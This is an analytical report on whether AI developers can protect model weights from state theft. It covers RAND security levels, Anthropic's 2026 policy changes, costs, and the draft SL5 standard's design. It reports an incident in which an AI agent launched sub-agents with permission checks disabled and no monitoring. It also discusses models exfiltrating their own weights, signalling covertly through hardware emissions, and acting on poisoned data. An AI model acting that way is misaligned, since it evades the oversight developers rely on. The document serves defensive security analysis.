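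In August, Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but without the caveats outsiders cannot tell how complete the controls are. This weakens Anthropic's complaint that RAND judged it from outside.

### Two successful trial attacks

In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts, according to Harjas (2026) in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. The news report that Harjas cites says the hackers used Anthropic's Claude, reached OpenAI's internal code and submitted a harmless change as proof. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) says they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme. In October, testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service,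 through flaws in other companies' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called the Slack break-in the scariest of the recent hacks.

A successful attack is in one respect better evidence than a rating, because it shows that the method works. Harjas argues that if start-ups can break in within hours, state hackers could easily steal the companies' secrets. This is a reasonable inference for code and internal documents, since a state can do what a start-up can and has far more people and time.

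The inference is weaker for weights. The testers reached code in one case and messages in the other, and an intruder who wanted the weights would still have had to get past the controls that protect them. Either kind of access could help, though the attack could still fail later. Internal code may show where the weights are and which programs handle them, and someone who can read staff messages could write a convincing request to the employee who has to approve access.

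Trial attacks also don't show how often attacks succeed, because people seldom hear about the attempts that failed. Afterwards, companies can close the route that the testers used. Hacktron's break-in therefore shows that a small team could get through part of OpenAI's defences in July, but not how likely a state would have been to reach the weights in December.

None of this shows that a state has stolen any weights, since a weakness can exist without an attacker having used it. But a company can't always be sure it would have noticed a theft. The *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* commentary describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off and no monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number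 of jobs, and a careful spy would avoid doing anything so visible.

### Whether the companies could have done better

Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests that a private company can improve its security quickly once it makes this a priority. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic said that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that Mythos, its new, more capable class of model, was a likely target for well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

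One result was that fewer human and automated accounts had standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. RAND had included this among its urgent recommendations in 2024, and Anthropic could do it without new technology or a government's powers, so at least part of the weakness probably came from earlier choices about priorities.

The August report still excluded state attackers, however, even though most teams had met their criteria by mid-July, when the period it covered ended. A few months of intense work therefore improved Anthropic's security, but not enough to bring state attackers into scope. This result is compatible with the private-firm version of the claim but doesn't establish it, because a longer or more expensive programme might have succeeded.

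According to Mehta, Rosen said that better protection would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, which would give companies an incentive to hold back on security, of the kind that worried Ladish. Rosen also wanted the government to provide classified threat assessments and expertise, while Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do a lot more themselves.

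Companies can hire some of the expertise they lack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired people from American intelligence to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. Former intelligence officers are an obvious source of the first-hand experience with state attackers that RAND wants security staff to have at SL4. But their experience will become outdated, and they no longer have routine access to the government's latest secret reports on what foreign services are planning.

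Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It intends to finish this work by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research, according to the August report (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz complains that the security of the weights is "still stuck at ASL-3". Anthropic would have little reason to plan such research if it accepted the impossibility version. But it described the projects as ambitious and possibly unconventional explorations, which suggests that in August 2026 it did not yet know how to stop a top-priority operation.

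## Anthropic's 2026 policy change and whether a private firm can do it alone

On 24 February 2026, six months before its August risk report, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it has used since September 2023 to manage catastrophic risks from its models. In it, Anthropic withdrew a promise to meet the highest safeguards whatever its rivals did. It explained that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and quoted RAND's 2024 assessment of SL5 as an example. Most of the argument supports the claim that a company cannot sustain strict security while its rivals do without it, which is weaker than the private-firm version it sounds like.

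### The argument in steps

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against the theft of weights, if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Its argument for giving up this approach has seven steps. The fifth comes from the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the others from the announcement.

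1. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 alone and at a reasonable cost.
2. Higher levels may be different, and "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action".
3. SL5 illustrates the difficulty, because RAND called it "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.
4. Collective action is not close. Governments have moved slowly, and tests of dangerous capabilities give such ambiguous results that Anthropic cannot use them to make a strong case to others.
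5. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.
6. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.
7. It should therefore commit itself only to what it expects to achieve regardless of its rivals, and publish the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

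The second step is only that the safeguards "might" be impossible, which is enough for the conclusion. The fifth step could support the conclusion even if every safeguard were possible, since a company may decline to adopt one that would leave it far behind its competitors. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem".

"Collective action" can mean that competitors accept the same burdens or that a government uses its powers to help. RAND's remark was about government help. Even if every AI company agreed to meet SL5, the agreement would not give any of them access to an intelligence service's files. The third step is therefore a reason to seek help from the state, and the fifth is a reason to seek a rule that binds rivals.

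### The policy's own table

Anthropic's policy includes a table of dangerous capabilities. For each one, it gives the company's own plans and its recommendations to the industry. Three of the four rows deal with the theft of weights:

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
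| Help expert teams to make new and far more destructive ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the attackers |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, including AI research | "Moonshot" security research, and AI analysis of development records for threats | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", set by the strongest attackers outside a safety regime |

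The mentions of SL4 are the same in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, but Anthropic changed the definitions of the two higher thresholds. In February, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, it was either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that probably came from automation.

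Anthropic explains its caution by quoting RAND's statement that SL5 is impossible, but it recommends only SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. So the quotation cannot explain why Anthropic promises only ASL-3 or better for its own models while telling the industry that more dangerous models need about SL4.

The best reply on Anthropic's behalf is that it recommends SL4 only if other countries cooperate. Anthropic writes that security should match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and that members of such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. SL4 might be enough against everyone else if China joined, but otherwise the requirement could rise to SL5, which RAND said nobody could reach. This reading also helps with another difficulty in the table. The stated aim for automated research is that theft, even by groups "backed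 by top-tier states", should not make catastrophe significantly more likely, but SL4 is not designed to stop those states' top-priority operations.

However, Anthropic does not state this reading explicitly, and a regime that binds the Chinese government would be much harder to achieve than one that binds a few American companies. Anthropic could also have promised SL4 for its own models by some date and left only SL5 to collective action. Its reason for not doing so must be either the fifth step, about falling behind, or doubts about SL4 that the RAND quotation does not support.

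Elsewhere, the policy suggests that Anthropic thinks a company with enough time could meet its recommendations and reach SL4, perhaps with government help. If Anthropic had a model that crossed the threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development for as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk along the lines of its recommendations, or until it lost its lead. If all the relevant competitors had strong safety measures, it would delay until it matched them. These commitments would make little sense if Anthropic thought no company could ever reach SL4, because the delay could then be endless.

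### Whether money is the obstacle

RAND puts the budget for a top-priority operation at up to $1 billion, and a leading developer handles far larger sums. Anthropic had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every five and a half days, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's commitments to buy computing power came to $895.4 billion.

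A state therefore cannot simply outspend a company of this size on a single operation. But matching the attacker's budget would not make the company safe, because it has to protect every route to the weights and the attacker needs only one. The billion dollars also excludes the tools and access that a state already has.

A more useful comparison is with the cost of an adequate defence. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, so a third would be $5.8 billion, only a little more than the $5 billion it spent on short-term computing power that quarter. The real share may be smaller, because budgets have grown a lot since Ladish's guess and some security costs do not rise in step with spending on chips. For example, reviewing a piece of software costs much the same whether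 it runs on ten thousand chips or a million.

Anthropic has little profit to pay for this. Spending on short-term computing power turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but most of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and derivatives, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). To pay for much stronger security, Anthropic would have to raise more capital or buy less computing power. It could do either, but buying less computing power would help its rivals.

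Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres is large even by these standards, but $30 billion, for example, would be a little over 3 per cent of Anthropic's computing commitments, which it will pay over several years. The estimate also does not separate the extra cost of security from the cost of an ordinary data centre, part of which a developer would have to pay anyway. Cost alone probably does not make strong security infeasible for the largest developers, though it might for a small company that trained a comparable model cheaply.

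### What strict security does to research

Loss of speed is a more serious obstacle, and RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights covers it in the most detail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts through a workshop and worksheets, interviewed eight, and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker. They thought most companies could reach the first two levels with little disruption. ISL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, brings noticeable restrictions, but these are within the range that defence contractors already accept.

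Under ISL4, staff would have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and submit publications for review. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and would be screened whenever they left a secure workspace. The secure facilities would have no wireless internet, and no one could see the most sensitive material without a second person present.

ISL5 would ban all remote work on the protected insights, and the company might house researchers on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret projects. RAND considered this limit especially hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. The rules would allow no exceptions, even when systems were down.

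These burdens fall on companies that want to protect what their researchers know, which is harder to contain than weights. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights only at ISL2. Such a company would avoid many of the restrictions on its researchers' lives but would still have to restrict access to the weights. Estimates of the burden of protecting weights will therefore tend to be too high if they are based on the insights report.

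RAND doesn't estimate how much research would slow, but even a modest delay could be expensive. According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still held, a developer whose methods fell two months behind would need about 19 per cent more computing power than its rivals to match them (2^(2/8) ≈ 1.19). For a company with Anthropic's computing bill, that would come to billions of dollars a year.

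The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of strong security justified the costs for a particular company, which is a separate question from whether the company could pay them. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its costs generally did not dispute that security was needed or that the costs were high.

### Powers that a company cannot buy

Some obstacles would remain even if a company had unlimited money and no competitors. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that private companies cannot secure their unreleased models alone because they lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources". Its evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. It cites a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system and the case of a former Google employee charged with stealing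 AI trade secrets, which show that companies have had poor security but not that they are unable to improve it. It also cites Chinese operations that breached the State Department, even though the department had all the government's tools and authorities.

The argument is stronger for particular government powers, such as vetting staff. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its November 2026 stock market listing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". A company can check references and documents, but a capable intelligence service can forge both. A government is more likely to notice the deception because it can compare an applicant's story with secret information about foreign agents.

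Gathering intelligence about attacks is another power of this kind. An agency that has penetrated a foreign service may learn of an operation before it begins, while a company usually has to wait for signs of it on its network. Companies are similarly limited in counterintelligence. According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles that watch its staff, and OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. These people can investigate what an employee does on company systems, but they can no longer get a warrant to monitor the foreign intelligence officer who may be paying that employee.

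A government could share some of these powers without taking over the company. The Cipher Brief proposes classified briefings on threats to AI developers. Nevo's essay on a sprint to SL5, published by the Washington think tank IFP, proposes faster security clearances for key industry staff and official screening of people with access to sensitive systems. Such screening might require exceptions to employment law, and the essay cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates America's civilian nuclear power, as a precedent for them. It also suggests that agencies release tamper-proofing technology that the government has sometimes been unwilling to share.

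Strictly speaking, a company that needs this help cannot protect its weights alone, so the private-firm version of the claim holds. But the company could remain private and keep control of its models. The evidence that it needs the help is also weaker than it looks from the number of documents. RAND thought in 2024 that government assistance was likely to be necessary for all the SL5 measures, and in 2026 that some measures for ISL4 and ISL5 might require it. Nevo helped write both reports and the sprint essay, and Anthropic relied on the first report. These judgements are informed but not independent, and nobody has tested them by giving a well-funded company several years to try.

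### What a rule for every developer would change

Anthropic's fifth step supports only the weaker claim that a single firm cannot protect its weights adequately while its rivals do not protect theirs. The full private-firm version makes the stronger claim that no private firm could protect its weights adequately even if the law required all of them to.

A rule that bound every American developer would remove most of the competitive penalty for spending money or time on security, but not the penalty relative to Chinese developers, who could keep working at full speed. Before the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, The Cipher Brief cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind. Suppose the lead is eight months, better security delays American developers by two months, and a theft would erase the whole lead. The rule would then preserve more of the lead on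 average if it reduced the chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points. A theft would probably erase only part of the lead, since the thief would not get all the know-how needed to build the next model, so the reduction might have to be larger. But a foreign rival does not by itself make strict security self-defeating.

Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, favours such a rule. She told the Financial Times that the labs could improve their security a great deal and "should frankly be required to", as Mehta reports. Faisal adds that she saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks and what they spend on cybersecurity. If she is right, private firms could be much more secure than they are now, so their present weaknesses are poor evidence for the private-firm version of the claim. Her remark does not show that they could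 stop a top-priority operation, because a company could improve enough to reach SL4 and still need a government's help to go further.

Anthropic has since delayed training without waiting for a rule. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making sure a model behaves as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The policy already allowed for this. Since April, Anthropic had said it might pause in situations its formal commitments did not cover, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

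The delay counts against the strongest reading of the fifth step, on which no company can slow down unless its competitors do. But it is a small sacrifice. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company that accepts one six-week delay might still refuse permanent restrictions on how its researchers work. The announcement also does not specify how much of the time will go to security, or what level of security Anthropic expects to reach.

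The proposal for a sprint to SL5 gives the state a much larger part. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work over two to three years. For example, the military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, and the Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware comes from and who could tamper with it on the way. Nevo thought the companies' own plans fell short. When the essay appeared, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

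The sprint aims to have the tools ready before anyone decides whether to use them. The essay argues that this would not in itself slow AI development. Government agencies could then use the tools, or companies could adopt them, either by choice or because the law required it. This part of the proposal would allow a private firm to reach SL5 after the state has paid for the research. The proposal for full-scale data centres is less compatible with a private firm doing so, because the government would own them, as it owns the Department of Energy's national laboratories. However, the essay calls for a feasibility study before any construction, including whether existing commercial facilities could be upgraded to SL5.

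## The draft Security Level 5 standard and what prevention would require

Nevo's sprint would develop security tools before anyone decided to use them. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, is doing something similar with help from AI companies' security staff. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of a standard for protecting models against top-priority state operations. The draft is detailed enough to count against the impossibility version of the claim. But it is a design rather than a working defence, and it covers only models that a company uses internally.

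### The task force and its timetable

Lisa Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts it. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said the task force had about 40 members. By March 2026, its technical track alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre providers. Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

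Such people know what AI companies can tolerate and what states can do, so their design deserves more weight than an outsider's. But according to the acknowledgements, being named there does not necessarily mean endorsing the contents. Helping to write a standard also does not commit anyone's employer to follow it.

The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nobody can put up a shielded building or design a new chip in six months, so most of the work would have to be done in advance. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. It consists of additions to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency.

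The timetable may be too slow for the models that matter most. The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the host institute, says that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research does. If a company waited until it had such a model before deciding to switch, the model could be exposed for another six months. So even if the task force meets its target, the not-yet version of the claim could still be true when the weights first become most worth stealing.

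### The design from the outside in

The company's SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop at home has no network path to the models. The network can join several sites, including an office in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product should not expose it.

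This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those that train or run the model. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and programmers cannot write and run code there interactively. Staff and AI agents do most of their work elsewhere on the network and send requests to the model. This defends against stolen accounts and dishonest employees, since most people can use the model without access to its weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave.

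The next barrier is in the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. In an ordinary data centre, an intruder who controls the host computer may be able to read the memory of the chips attached to it. Under the draft, an accelerator must prove cryptographically that it is a genuine chip running approved code before it receives any weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. Before restoring access, it encrypts anything the host could then read. It also encrypts data sent to other accelerators, to protect against someone tapping the connections between them.

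An air gap does not stop eavesdropping on stray radiation, which Van Eck demonstrated in 1985, so the draft borrows from the American government's rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. The walls block radio signals, separate equipment conditions the power supply to keep information from leaking through the power lines, and staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that process protected models have their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also consider the less familiar risk that an advanced model could vary its hardware's emissions to send a covert message.

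The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels to guard against spies on the staff. Everyone fills in a private version of the form that Americans complete for a government security clearance. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and people who know them. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, and those at the fifth accept restrictions on their work after they leave. Only people at the fifth level may enter the shielded areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them from the fifth level, must approve any operation on the weights.

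Supply-chain checks are meant to catch equipment altered before it arrives. The company inspects components, by X-ray for example, and tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work. Sampling is weak protection against rare tampering. If a foreign service had altered one chip in a hundred, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50), and a well-hidden change might pass the test anyway. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other mechanism, so they also want chipmakers to guard against tampering throughout design and production.

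The draft treats outside data as another supply that an enemy could contaminate. Training data, documents and code stay in a separate staging area until they pass an automated check, and people review what the software flags. The main worry is that hidden instructions or poisoned examples could make a model act against its owner's interests.

Some of these measures address sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that if China caught up with America, each side would have more reason to sabotage the other's models. The draft lets a company adopt fewer of the building rules if it is worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys. The whole design therefore costs more than preventing theft of the weights would.

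### How the data cap works

The limit on outgoing data exploits the size of the weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, explain that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. For theft over a network, the shortest possible time is

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second.

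A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days. The last column of the table below uses RAND's assumption that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy all 2 terabytes | Time if a tenth is enough |
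|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

The slowest of these speeds is close to RAND's suggested cap for SL4. Even 185 days is short for an OC5 operation, which can last for years. Thiergart and colleagues would have each company choose a speed limit that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, and they list the right threshold as an open question.

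It is uncertain how much a thief could compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers might make them 16 to 100 times smaller, which would cut the 185 days to between about 2 and 12. However, the paper's main tests used small models, and it assumed that the thief could not physically carry a drive out. For two years of protection against hundredfold compression, a developer would need to limit outgoing data to about 2.5 kilobits per second.

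Such low limits also restrict legitimate work. Rinberg and colleagues put an uncompressed token of text at just under 17 bits, so 25 kilobits per second is enough for about 1,500 tokens per second. If an AI agent writes 50 tokens per second, 30 agents would use up that limit. A limit of 2.5 kilobits per second would support only three. A company with thousands of agents doing research could not send everything those agents wrote out of the enclave.

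Compression helps the defender because text is generally easier to compress than weights. Rinberg and colleagues compressed model-written text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything. When the model first rewrote its answer as briefly as possible, the result was about 3 per cent of the original size. At 25 kilobits per second, the first rate would raise the number of agents from 30 to about 300, and the second to about 1,000. Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or having it send only a plan that a less capable model outside the enclave can carry out.

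Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme arrangement in which the powerful model sends out only yes-or-no answers. A small model attempts a problem, asks the powerful model ten questions about its attempt and then revises it, so only ten bits have to leave the enclave. Of the problems that the small model had failed and the powerful model had solved, the small model then solved 23 to 72 per cent on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. But it did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, which suggests that most of the improvement came from checking its work. The powerful model could also refer to the correct solutions. The experiment therefore does not show that a company could run its research through such a narrow channel.

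Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic, but this is a looser form of the cap because it relies on someone noticing the theft. In May 2025, Anthropic said it hoped to eventually lower the limits enough to make it very difficult for a thief to finish copying the weights undetected, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems".

### Ways around the cap

Neither a cap on network traffic nor the air gap stops someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. To prevent this kind of theft, the design relies on encryption, guarded doors and a rule that two people must be present, so two recruited employees would be more dangerous than a highly skilled hacker.

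The draft's cap on outgoing data prevents an enclave from sending a full set of weights to another site, so staff must carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives. A thief who stole such a drive would also need the key. Under the draft, keys stay in protected hardware inside the accelerators, so the danger is greatest if someone can steal a key or copy the weights before encryption.

Multiple copies also weaken the cap. If a company kept the same model in ten enclaves, each with a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief who had broken into all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in 18.5 days instead of 185. The company would therefore have to set one limit for all its copies combined. The thief would still have to get the data from the wider SL5 network across the air gap.

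The cap is almost useless for protecting ideas. Thiergart pointed out that an algorithmic secret can be a few lines of code, which would pass through even the tightest limit in seconds. The model's answers also have to leave the enclave, and someone who collected enough of them could use them to distill the model. The draft lists both research secrets and outputs as assets to protect, but it has to rely on other controls to protect them.

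### Parts of the design that do not exist yet

No commercial accelerator that Thiergart and colleagues discuss meets all their requirements. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, while the draft requires the accelerator to control both itself. Commercial suppliers also do not promise protection against physical attack. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reports that Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, did not support this kind of protection at all as of an October 2025 workshop.

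A protected area on the main processor can extend its protection to an accelerator that has none built in. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes this workaround, which comes from a 2025 white paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs. But it again makes the accelerator's security depend on the host, which the draft is meant to avoid. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also describes existing protected areas as insufficient for some highly sensitive national security uses.

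Even if the chips ran only approved code, an intruder might be able to send out weights by running operations in the right order, such as copying a block of memory and then sending out a result, though each may be harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues know of two promising remedies. A chip could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or a company could combine many operations into larger units and verify that these leak nothing. They do not yet know whether either would work for all the training and research a company needs to do.

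Writing a specification is much quicker than producing hardware that meets it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a separate standard from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to approved machines. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. The SL5 draft faces a similar gap between specification and hardware. Chipmakers need years to add a security feature because they must include it before they finalise the design.

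Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether any long-distance connection between sites can be safe from a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Training one model across several data centres requires the sites to keep exchanging large updates. This is already difficult because enclaves at different sites cannot connect directly, and it would be harder still without safe long-distance links. One idea in the draft, labelled speculative, is for couriers to carry the updates between sites once a day. If that proves too slow, a developer would have to fit its training into a single facility or accept weaker security.

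The hardest gap to close is detecting malicious data. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that "breakthroughs" are necessary. This supports the impossibility version less than it may seem to, because the gap is a bigger problem for preventing sabotage than for preventing theft. A model corrupted by poisoned data might try to send out its own weights, but the cap would slow that transfer just as it would slow a human thief's. The gap would matter more if the model could also persuade staff to approve a large transfer or help an intruder obtain the keys.

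### A design is not a demonstration

A detailed proposal by experienced engineers makes the impossibility version harder to believe. The engineers can describe most of the gaps and suggest ways to fill them, which we would not expect if prevention were impossible in principle. The cap is especially useful evidence because its protection against network theft follows from arithmetic, provided that the hardware enforces it and the thief has no other way to get the weights out.

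The draft keeps RAND's modest wording, that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, and doesn't guarantee that it would. The task force also set out to make SL5 possible, so experts who thought it hopeless had little reason to join. Their absence from the list of contributors isn't evidence that such experts are rare, and some people argue that no design could work.

Thiergart herself said in the 2025 talk that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and that containment could only buy time. Her claim concerns a model that tries to escape and is far more capable than the people guarding it. A developer could keep a foreign state from stealing today's weights even if it could not contain such a model indefinitely.

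Better evidence may come from trials. According to MATS, a research training programme with which Thiergart works, the SL5 team is now building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. If skilled attackers repeatedly failed to get weights out of such a facility, the case against the impossibility version would be much stronger. Such trials might show whether the cap works, but they would reveal little about whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee who had worked at a data centre for ten years.

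### Models that customers can use

The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 network, so a company cannot sell access to a model from inside it. MATS describes the aim as protecting the companies' "core internal operations". In 2025 Thiergart was unsure whether anyone could keep running models at SL5, and counted this among the open research problems. The draft allows internal use, since staff can send requests to a model in an enclave, but it leaves open whether a company could run models for customers at SL5.

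A strict cap is much harder to maintain for a public service. If the service sent, say, a million tokens per second, it would need about 17 megabits per second for uncompressed text. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the 2 terabytes in about 11 days. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size would allow a cap ten times lower, and the copy would then take about 111 days, which is probably still well within the useful life of a frontier model. Pictures or video would need far more capacity than text.

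A company that kept its best model internal for a year and then released it through ordinary cloud services would therefore get SL5 protection only for that year. This could still be valuable, because Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to get a growing share of a model's value from using it in their own research, and a rival that got the weights a year late would have missed that year of research. But nothing in the draft contradicts the claim that states will steal the weights of every widely used commercial model.

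### How much of the state a company would need

The draft gives the private-firm version some support because many of its measures imitate government ones. Thiergart and colleagues call their staff vetting the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, and they doubt that it is enough. Laws in some US states, such as California and Illinois, may limit how closely a company can monitor its employees. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and they suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

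In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, requires industry and government to work together. This implies that a private firm could reach SL4 without government help and would need it only against top-priority operations.

Government procedures would not solve everything, even if the government offered them. Thiergart thought official clearances were too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreign engineers who would be hard to replace with Americans. She also thought the strict separation of information in secret government programmes would make AI researchers too unproductive. In her view, companies should adapt what the government already has where they can and invent replacements where they cannot. She suggested that the government could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach SL4 or SL5.

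A state could easily give some of the help. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft requires, and government contractors can already use them. Contractors may also get access to the Pentagon's list of trusted chip suppliers.

Accreditation is another example. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that its buildings meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. Their doubt is reasonable, since the certifier works for a company that may be in a hurry to use the building. A government inspector could check the building independently without running the facility.

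## The LessWrong dispute over whether any security could be enough

Some people with security experience think that no design could keep a determined state out. jbash, a pseudonymous former security professional, argued this on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The discussion began in late 2024 under a post about what to do once AI makes AI research ten times faster. Another commenter put numbers on the standard that jbash thought nobody could reach.

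### A definition with numbers

The other commenter wrote that a developer with such a model would want "state-proof" security, and jbash replied that there is no such thing. The commenter then defined "state-proof" as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. In the earlier notation, p(e*, d, T) could be at most 0.1 to 0.2, where T is two years. The commenter's standard is stricter than RAND's definition of SL5, which requires only a plausible claim to stop "most" such operations.

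At first, jbash took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest aims, as important as the regime's survival. The other commenter meant one of the three most important hacking operations of the year, which is roughly RAND's OC5. Even against this weaker attacker, jbash thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file for two years while it is in use.

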